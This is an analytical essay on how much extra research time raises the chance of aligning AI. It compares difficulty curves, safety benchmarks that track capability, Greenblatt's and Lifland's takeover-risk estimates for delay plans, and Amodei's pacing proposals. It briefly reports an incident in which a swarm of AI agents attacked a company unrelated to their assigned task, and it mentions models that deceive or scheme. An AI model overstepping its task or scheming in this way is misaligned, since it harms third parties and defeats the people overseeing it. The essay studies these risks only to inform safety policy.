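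Soares was answering researchers who defend work that speeds up AI by arguing that it helps alignment even more. If AGI is 26 years away, a project that completes all 900 parallel researcher-years but brings AGI two years closer causes alignment to fail when it would otherwise have succeeded.

If the longest piece takes S years, and N people share the other P researcher-years, the time needed is

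T = max(S, P/N).

Hiring lowers only P/N, so it stops helping once P/N falls below S. An extra calendar year helps in either case.

Soares expects theory to be the slow part. A new way of thinking about minds might need a generation of researchers who grew up with a half-finished version of it. Studying the behaviour of existing models is easier to divide among many people.

The history of steam engines partly fits this pattern. *How hard a problem is alignment?* estimates that the science of thermodynamics took 500 to 1,200 person-years, about 4% of all the work on steam-engine safety, and that most of it came before the large inspection services of the late nineteenth century. Hiring more inspectors in 1830 would not have produced the science sooner.

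Nobody knows whether any part of alignment takes 25 years, and there are reasons to doubt it. The same essay predicts that AI safety will resemble nuclear or air safety, where people add layers of precautions and seldom wait for a single hard discovery. It gives cryptography as an example of a field that does depend on such discoveries.

Bostrom's argument for a pause after AGI exists raises a different objection. If the slow work can't start until researchers have the real system, a year of research now is worth less than a year then, and bringing AGI forward might do less harm than Soares's model implies. But the pause would have to last as long as the slow work, and Bostrom's pauses are mostly under two years. AIs doing the research may also shorten the sequence because they can think faster than people, although experiments that need long training runs would still take time.

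Adding people could also help by letting the field try more approaches. If each of ten independent approaches has a 5% chance of working within 25 years, the chance that at least one works is about 40%. People in the field have disagreed about whether this happens. Some report that newcomers mostly join existing research programmes, take up the time of the best senior researchers and make the field more cautious about unusual ideas. On that view, a slower period with fewer newcomers might produce more new directions than a period of rapid hiring.

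### Scores that rise without alignment research

To measure what alignment research has achieved, rather than how much effort went into it, researchers need a score that rises when the research succeeds and stays level when models merely become more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked in *Safetywashing* whether common safety benchmarks (standard tests with published scores) have this property.

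They first gave 26 chat models a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning and combined the results into one capability score per model, which captured about 71% of the variation between models. They then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, 0% means they are unrelated, and a negative figure means more capable models tend to do worse on the safety benchmark. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

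| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising what is morally acceptable | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Three jailbreak tests | Refusing disguised harmful requests | −28% to −43% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −81% to −88% |

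Around half of the benchmarks closely tracked capability. Developers could raise those scores by training a larger model and then present the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. Whether a benchmark tracks capability can depend on the scoring formula. Two common measures of whether a model is appropriately confident had correlations of 95.5% and 20.1% with accuracy on the same questions.

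A property that correlates highly with capability can still be important. If larger models are more truthful, that part of the danger shrinks as models grow. But a delay wouldn't speed this up, because the improvement comes from capability, not research time.

Suppose a safety score rises 5 points a year, 4 because models become more capable and 1 because of safety research. Someone reading the record would expect the score to rise 5 points during a one-year pause on capability, but it would rise only 1. A record can also understate the value of research time, because growing capability can cancel out what research adds, as with the failure rates of language models.

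Capability distorts some test records more than others. Raters' preference for the answers of instruction-trained models resembles MT-Bench, so comparisons between generations of models are weak evidence about research. Comparing one model before and after training, as OpenAI did with covert actions, avoids the problem because capability barely changes. Among image classifiers trained to resist manipulated pictures, Ren and colleagues found that scores on a test of that resistance had a −42% correlation with ordinary accuracy. The image record therefore measures something other than ordinary accuracy, although more computing did raise it.

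Scores on newer tests of how models behave when they act on their own seem less tied to capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 10% between safety and general ability. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares successive models in nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. Misbehaviour fell in five families and rose in four, by as much as 22.8 percentage points.

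These tests could in principle show what research achieves, but they often disagree. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four tests of agent safety on up to 22 models, and the three tests that most models completed ranked the same 18 models differently. Two of the tests seemed to trade off against each other across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but this pattern disappeared across 18. On one benchmark, a program that always answers "unsafe" would score higher than five of 21 models. The tests cover different behaviours, so the researchers don't treat the disagreement as proof that any test is invalid.

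*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) found the same difficulty on a larger scale, across 56 benchmarks and 53 models. Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing were often only weakly correlated. Scores on one popular bias test correlated more strongly with reasoning ability than with scores on other bias tests, yet it is often the only bias test that companies report when they release a model.

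Ren and colleagues also conclude that theorising about alignment is a counterproductive guide for research. Their data support the narrower claim that verbal arguments are a poor way to predict which tests will track capability. They measured alignment by how much people like a model's answers, which provides little evidence about the failures that worry theorists.

### From Olah's scale to a curve

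Without a trustworthy score, people use comparisons like those on Olah's scale. *How hard a problem is alignment?* estimates that the rocketry that led to the Apollo landings took about 3.5 million person-years and that alignment has received about 10,000 so far. Readers can use its figures to turn their beliefs about most of the scale's labels into a curve.

Imagine someone who spreads their belief as follows:

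- 10% that alignment is trivial, so that today's methods already suffice
- 25% that it is as hard as steam-engine safety, anywhere from 15,000 to 30,000 researcher-years
- 35% that it lies between there and Apollo, with every doubling equally likely
- 15% that it resembles P versus NP
- 15% that it is impossible

For the P versus NP share, which no amount of work fits well, the table uses an equal chance of the right idea coming in each of the next 100 calendar years. The other shares depend on how fast research accumulates. If total research is growing by 21% a year, the field now does about 2,000 researcher-years annually. The table adds up the shares for a field that keeps that growth rate and for one that stays at its present size.

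| Years from now | Chance of success, growing field | Chance of success, field of constant size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 31% | 21% |
| 10 | 42% | 37% |
| 20 | 58% | 42% |
| 30 | 74% | 46% |

Neither column matches any of the simple curves. Both are almost flat for two years, rise steeply while the field passes through the steam-engine range, and then climb more slowly towards a ceiling of 85%. In the growing-field column, each year adds about 7 percentage points during the steep part and 1.5 afterwards. The later figures in that column are optimistic, since the field would need over 500,000 people, or their equivalent in AI labour, by year 30.

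Small changes in belief about difficulty move the steep part of the curve a long way. Someone who shifts the 25% from the steam engine to the range before Apollo gets a curve with no steep part in the next decade. According to the essay, the curve labeled "Anthropic" in Olah's diagram peaks between the steam engine and Apollo and has a second peak near impossible, which lowers the highest chance of success that more research time can reach.

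### Is the work 10–20% done?

The essay goes further and guesses that alignment is 10–20% done. It estimates that somewhere between 3,600 and 27,000 person-years of work have been done since 2001, and compares alignment with older problems after the same amount of work. Steam-engine safety reached 3,600 person-years around 1870, when engineers had safety valves and most of the relevant physics but still had 75–88% of the labour ahead of them. At 27,000 it was nearly or entirely finished. Rocketry reached 3,600 around 1945, with the V-2, and 27,000 around 1954, when most informed observers thought a Moon landing was decades or generations away. The essay says alignment seems less advanced than steam-engine safety was at that stage and more advanced than rocketry was. In support, it reviews the worries on a 2022 list by Yudkowsky and argues that several don't apply to language models.

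If the 10,000 person-years already spent are 10–20% of the research needed, the total is 50,000 to 100,000 person-years. Using the full range of estimates for past work, the total could be anywhere from 18,000 to 270,000.

The estimate of past work is the easiest part to criticize because it comes from language models whose estimates differed. Claude's estimates based on wider searches were 4,500–12,000 and 5,300–8,700 person-years, while ChatGPT's were 9,000–23,000 and 12,000–26,000. The author found no clear reason for the gap.

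The comparison with steam also depends on whether boiler inspectors are counted. They make up about two-thirds of that total, but they applied safety rules that others had worked out. Without them, steam-engine safety took between 2,600 and 9,500 person-years, so alignment may already have taken more work than steam did and still be unfinished. That would make alignment look harder than the essay suggests. Someone could reply that alignment will need its own inspectors, but then their work should count towards the work remaining.

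Measuring progress as a percentage also assumes that past work counts towards the finished job. The author acknowledges he can't rule out that aligning a superintelligence needs a new way of thinking, in which case much of the work so far may have been wasted. The steam engine and Apollo are also both problems that people solved, so comparing alignment with them skews towards optimism.

For the years remaining, the percentage by which research grows matters more than the total done so far. The table is based on an assumed 10,000 researcher-years to date and 2,000 more in the coming year at the present pace, an increase of 20%.

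| Yearly growth in staff | Years to finish if 20% is done | Years to finish if 10% is done |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 45 |
| 21% | 8 | 12 |
| 42% | 6 | 8 |

The essay assumes that superintelligence is 5 to 20 years away and sets a goal of finishing alignment within about five. It calls that goal doubtful, and proposes more than doubling the field's growth rate and, if possible, gaining more time. On these figures, doubling the growth rate would finish alignment two to four years sooner but still miss the five-year target, even though the field would have around 16,000 people by year six.

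Taken literally, the guess is close to a threshold curve. With staff growing at 21%, the chance of success is zero for eight years and reaches 100% by the twelfth. If the launch is five years away, a one-year delay leaves the chance at zero, and a four-year delay barely reaches the steep part of the curve. The author is less certain than that, so a curve showing his actual beliefs would rise earlier and stop short of 100%. If the remaining work includes one piece that takes 15 years in sequence, as Soares fears, every figure under 15 in the table is too low, however many people the field hires.

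## What one more year buys: the delay proposals of Greenblatt and Amodei on each curve

People who propose a delay seldom draw a curve, but some give numbers from which a reader can work one out. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gives more numbers than most. His *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) describes five situations that differ in how hard people try to prevent AI systems from taking control of the world.

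Under Plan A, governments cooperate internationally, AI develops slowly and researchers get about ten years for safety work. Under Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. Under Plan C, the leading AI company uses its lead of two to nine months for alignment, then quickly hands the remaining work to AI systems, perhaps clumsily. Under Plan D, a small team inside the company does what it can with limited computing power. Plan E involves almost no effort.

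Greenblatt puts the risk of a takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. If everything short of a takeover counts as success, ten years raise the chance of success from 25% to 93%, or 6.8 percentage points a year on average.

The plans in between show that the average is misleading. Greenblatt also helped to write a 2026 scenario, in which Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *AI 2040*, have the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It compares similar plans under the same letters. According to Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, Greenblatt's estimates there are a 20% risk under Plan C and 45% under Plan D. Combined with his 2025 figures, they give this:

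| Change of plan | Added time | Fall in risk | Odds of success multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| E to D | Almost none | 30 points | 3.7 |
| D to C | 2–9 months | 25 points | 3.3 |
| C to A | About 9½ years | 13 points | 3.3 |

The curve over time is steep for a few months and then nearly flat. Going from D to C gains between 33 and 150 points per year of added time, depending on how long the lead is, and going from C to A gains about 1.4 points per year.

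But the plans differ in political will as well as time. Moving from E to D adds 30 points with almost no extra time, because somebody in the company starts trying. A company that spends its lead on safety also has leaders who listen to their safety staff, so some of the 25 points between D and C would probably have come without any delay, and perhaps all of them would. Each row of the table multiplies the odds by a similar amount, which would also happen if only the seriousness of the effort mattered. We can't tell from Greenblatt's numbers how much a year would add if nothing else changed.

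The last row also conflicts with later estimates. Hamamoto reports that the scenario's co-authors individually gave its Plan A a 70% to 81% chance of avoiding a takeover, well below Greenblatt's 93% from the year before. If Greenblatt's own 2026 figure was in that range, he saw almost no gain over Plan C. The most likely explanation is that the later estimates allow for the agreement being badly run or collapsing, whereas the 2025 framework assumes the ten years.

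### A second set of estimates

Eli Lifland, another co-author, compared the plans by how long AI takes to go from automating programming to being able to seize control. Hamamoto reproduces his medians, which Lifland himself calls rough guesses:

| Plan | Length of that period | Chance of avoiding a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| D: race | 1 year | 25% |
| C: leading company spends some of its lead | 1.1 years | 40% |
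| C+: domestic regulation | 1.5 years | 45% |
| B: sabotage of China's programme | 2–3 years | 50% |
| A: verified international slowdown | 6 years | 72% |

The first step adds 15 points in about five weeks, which again can hardly be due to time alone. From Plan C to Plan A, each year adds about 6.5 points in Lifland's estimates and 1.4 in Greenblatt's. The comparison is rough because the two measure time differently. Part of the gap exists because Greenblatt gives Plan C an 80% chance of success, which leaves less to gain. In log-odds, each year adds 0.4 bits in Lifland's estimates and about 0.2 in Greenblatt's.

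Plan A also involves far more research per year. Lifland's comparison gives it a million researcher-years of safety work and Plan D only 200, a ratio of 5,000, or about 12 doublings. The 47-point difference between the plans is therefore just under 4 points per doubling. A six-year delay with the small team would help much less than the table shows.

Greenblatt concludes that people should mainly work on making Plans C and D go better, which fits his numbers. Moving five percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan C lowers the overall risk by 1.25 points. Moving 3.3 points from Plan D to Plan A would lower it by the same amount, but Hamamoto reports that the co-authors give Plan A only a 3% to 15% chance of happening.

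Even Greenblatt's Plan C asks for more time for safety than insiders expect. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the nonprofit behind *AI 2040*, asked for a show of hands from an audience of about 100 people, some 40% of them from leading AI companies. According to Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026), they typically expected the first company to automate its own research to have a three-month lead and to give up a third of it for safety. That is one month, half of the shortest lead in Plan C.

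### Amodei's extra year or two

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asks for less time than Plan A. He changed his mind about slowing down for two reasons. AI systems have been speeding up the development of their successors since roughly the summer of 2026, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, an AI company unrelated to their assigned task. Amodei thinks that a swarm with similar faults but the abilities of AI systems 6 to 12 months later could take over much of the internet.

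Amodei proposes that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that governments then try to reach an agreement with China. Training would continue, but more slowly. He believes that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers use it well. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists his four uses for the time: better day-to-day operations, alignment, interpretability and testing.

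Amodei's argument is partly about when the curve is steep. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time couldn't deceive or scheme coherently, and studying them would have been like doing psychology experiments on bacteria. He calls current models an almost endless gold mine for research. Bostrom gives the same reason for pausing late, but Amodei applies it to systems that already exist. The comparison with bacteria goes too far, though, because the 2017 method of learning from people's choices began with simulated robots and later worked on language models.

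Amodei doesn't put a number on "greatly." If it means halving the risk, researchers would have to remove 50% of the remaining risk in one year, or 29% a year over two. On Greenblatt's figures, going from Plan C to Plan A takes only about 10% a year. The faster rates are believable for failures that already have a good test, which AI researchers have reduced within days, but much less believable for failures that nobody has seen yet.

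OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with the proposal, and Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* also lists Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as supporters. President Trump rejected it, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper Global Times described it as a way to hold back China's AI.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) sets out principles for legislation, including a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model may help improve its successors. Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, and he thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". Anthropic adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment and delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks.

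Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomed the waiting period but argued that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown. He does not think researchers are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with help from AI systems. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, found no explanation of why Amodei believes that anyone can build such systems safely. Both objections concern the slope of the curve, because Amodei's proposal needs one that climbs nearly to the top within a couple of years, and he hasn't explained why it would.

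Lifland's group also estimated how much time these measures would buy:

| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are medians of wide ranges, and they assume that companies apply the waiting period to every small improvement. In the model, six weeks without pretraining delays dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Amodei calling the same delay "very substantial", but he was judging it by the ground lost in a close race.

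Another of Anthropic's steps may do more for alignment. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that the company moved more than 100 people from improving its models to alignment and security. If the field does about 2,000 researcher-years of work annually, 100 extra people would add about 18 days of the field's work each year. This is an upper estimate because it assumes they all work on alignment and are as good at it as existing researchers.

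### One year from even odds

None of these proposals includes a formula, so this comparison uses round numbers. Suppose a launch now has a 50% chance of success and a launch after ten more years of research has a 75% chance. Each curve must pass through those two points, which fixes its rate.

On the linear curve, each year adds a tenth of the 25 points. On the logistic curve, ten years raise the odds from 1:1 to 3:1, so each year multiplies them by the tenth root of 3, or 1.116. After one year the odds are 1.116:1 and the chance is 1.116/2.116, or 52.7%. With exponential decline, the risk halves in ten years, which means it falls by 6.7% of its current value each year, from 50% to 46.7% in the first. On the logarithmic curve with nine years of research already done, the first year's gain is

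25 · ln(10/9) / ln(19/9) = 25 · 0.105 / 0.747 ≈ 3.5 points.

| Curve | Gain in the next year | Gain in the first two years | Gain in the tenth year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2.5 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| Logistic | 2.7 | 5.5 | 2.1 |
| Exponential decline of risk | 3.3 | 6.5 | 1.8 |
| Logarithmic | 3.5 | 6.7 | 1.8 |

The curves give similar results, putting the chance of success between 62.5% and 64.8% after five years. The exact Pareto formula, which the logarithmic curve approximates, is steeper at the start and adds 4.7 percentage points in the next year. People who disagree about whether alignment has diminishing returns could still agree that a year adds about 3 percentage points.

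A threshold curve can't pass through both points, because on it the chance is either zero or 100%. Someone who believes in a threshold but doesn't know where it lies might think there is a 50% chance we have already passed it and a 25% chance, spread evenly, that we will pass it in the next ten years. For that person, the next year has a 1 in 40 chance of taking us from zero to 100% and otherwise changes nothing, so the expected gain is again 2.5 percentage points.

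On these curves, Amodei's extra year or two would add 2.5 to 6.7 points, and the risk after two years would still be at least 43%. That isn't a great reduction, so he must have a steeper curve in mind than any in the table. His waiting period would add about half a point if it delays the automation of research by two months, but 5 points or more if those months were as valuable as the ones between Greenblatt's Plans D and C. The difference comes from how productive research is just before the dangerous systems arrive, which the four formulas can't capture because they use steady rates.

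### The same year for a pessimist

Now keep the same yearly rates but start from a 2% chance of success.

| Curve | Gain in the next year | Chance after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2.5 points | 27% |
| Logistic | 0.2 points | 5.8% |
| Exponential decline of risk | 6.6 points | 51% |
| Logarithmic | 3.5 points | 27% |

A year now raises the chance of alignment almost 30 times as much on the exponential curve as on the logistic one. This is because the logistic slope divided by the exponential slope, both given in the first section, is (k/g) · P. With the rates above, k is 0.110 and g is 0.069, so the ratio is 1.6 · P. It is 0.8 at a 50% chance, 1 at 63%, and 0.03 at 2%, so the two slopes can differ greatly only when P is small.

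The two pessimists mean different things by a 2% chance. The one using the logistic curve thinks, like Yudkowsky, that the work is far short of what is needed. The one using the exponential curve thinks the field lacks one key idea that anybody might have at any time, so starting from 2% doesn't make an extra year of research less useful.

It may be unfair to give both pessimists the same rates, since ten years take one to 5.8% and the other to 51%. If they instead also agree on a 27% chance after ten years, the next year is worth 0.65 percentage points on the logistic curve, 2.5 on the linear, 2.8 on the exponential and 3.5 on the logarithmic. This removes much of the gap, but the highest figure is still about five times the lowest. A pessimist with a logistic curve gets most of the benefit in the later years, so would want a long delay or none.

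The curve's shape matters less again for optimists. Someone who starts from a 90% chance of success gains 0.7 percentage points from one more year on the exponential curve and 0.9 on the logistic.

### Averaging over curves

Nobody has to pick one curve. If someone gives weight w₁ to the first curve, w₂ to the second and so on, the expected gain from a year is

w₁ · Δ₁ + w₂ · Δ₂ + …,

where each Δ is the gain in percentage points on that curve. At even odds, any mixture of the four curves gives between 2.5 and 3.5 points, so the weights aren't worth much argument.

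At 2%, the value of the next year depends almost entirely on the weight given to each curve. A pessimist who is 90% sure of the logistic curve and gives 10% to exponential decline should value the year at 0.9 · 0.23 + 0.1 · 6.56, or about 0.86 points. Three-quarters of that comes from exponential decline, the curve they think is probably wrong. To defend a value near 0.2, they would have to be about 99% sure of the logistic curve, and there is no evidence that could justify that much confidence.

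They won't find out quickly who was right, either. A year without a solution lowers their 10% only to about 9.4%, because even on the exponential curve the solution had just a 1 in 15 chance of arriving that year. After ten years without one, the 10% would fall to about 5.5%. Both estimates also depend on people recognising a solution if one arrived.

Averaging the heights first and then reading off a slope gives the wrong answer. Someone who gives 60% to a logistic curve that stands at 2% and 40% to one that stands at 50% puts the overall chance of success today at 21%. A single logistic curve at 21% would gain 1.9 points in a year, but the weighted average of the gains on the two curves is 1.2 points. The single curve overstates the gain because it places humanity a fifth of the way up, while the person believes humanity is either near the bottom or in the middle.

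If the mixture of curves includes a threshold, a pause renewed annually can end before the threshold is reached, just as it can under Binder's stopping rule. Suppose a person thinks the chance of aligning AI is near zero now and assigns 20% probability to alignment needing exactly eight more years. Under that belief, none of the first seven years is worthwhile on its own. Governments that judge each year separately may therefore stop before the eighth, which would have added 20 percentage points to the chance of success.

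### What a year has to gain

A year of delay can also lose something, and the commonest worry is that a less careful rival launches first. Call the chance of this q, the careful developer's chance of success today P, and the rival's chance R. If the careful developer waits a year and gains Δ, the overall chance of success is (1 − q) · (P + Δ) + q · R. Waiting is better than launching now if

Δ > q · (P − R) / (1 − q).

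With P at 50%, R at 25% and a 10% chance of being overtaken, the extra year has to add 2.8 percentage points to P to break even. It adds more than that on the exponential and logarithmic curves and slightly less on the linear and logistic ones, so a half-point difference in slope can settle a close decision.

The table gives the highest chance of being overtaken at which waiting a year is still worthwhile, assuming the rival is half as likely to succeed.

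| Curve | Careful developer at 50%, rival at 25% | Careful developer at 2%, rival at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 9% | 71% |
| Logistic | 10% | 19% |
| Exponential decline of risk | 12% | 87% |
| Logarithmic | 12% | 78% |

The pessimist can accept a larger risk of being overtaken on every curve, even the logistic one, where a year adds only 0.2 points. A careful launch that would almost certainly fail isn't worth much, so the pessimist loses little if a careless rival goes first. The argument that "we must get there before them" is strongest for people who think their own launch would probably go well.

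Those limits are low for someone at 50%, given how close the race is. Freedom Bunker reports Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A company that waited a year alone would almost certainly lose its lead. If the chance of losing it were 50%, the year would have to add 25 points, and at 90% it would have to add 225, which is impossible. Google released four new frontier models in the weeks before Anthropic announced its delay, so a company can't count on rivals to follow its example.

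Waiting just three months adds 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points to the chance of alignment if that chance starts at 50%, which offsets only a 2% to 4% chance of being overtaken.

This is why the proposals go beyond what one company can do alone. An agreement among companies lowers q directly. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei also wants tighter limits on chip sales to China and better protection against model theft. Hamamoto describes an argument from the *AI 2040* team that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because they'd have weaker American models to learn from and fewer leaked methods. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei says, but Lifland considers it far too short to provide the years that safety requires. He would pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US is serious,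 and then negotiate.

The result also depends on R. If the rival is nearly as careful as the leader, with a 45% chance of success against the leader's 50%, waiting a year on the logistic curve is worthwhile even with a 35% chance of being overtaken. The show of hands at Kokotajlo's talk suggests that insiders don't expect the leading company to be especially careful. If they're right, falling behind would reduce the chance of success by less than the company's executives may think.

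An international agreement replaces the risk of being overtaken with the risk that the agreement collapses. In *AI 2040*, China builds data centres in Canada and the US builds them in Mongolia, where each could be seized or destroyed if the deal broke down. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that the US could copy its models and methods elsewhere before losing its data centres. The agreement therefore lasts only while both governments believe a race would be too dangerous, and that belief could change with a new president or a shift in public opinion. Hamamoto cites two precedents from the writer Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario. The START treaties on nuclear weapons held for decades before the last one expired in 2026, while the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

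The same formula applies to the risk that an agreement collapses, with the damage from a collapse replacing P − R. Suppose an agreement has a 10% chance of collapsing each year, and a collapse would lower the chance of success by 20 points because the race would restart in a hurry. Each further year then has to add at least 2.2 points. Starting from even odds and the rates above, each of the first six years adds that much on the exponential and logarithmic curves, as do about the first nine on the logistic curve and all ten on the linear one. The four curves give similar results for the first year, but the best time to stop differs between them by several years.
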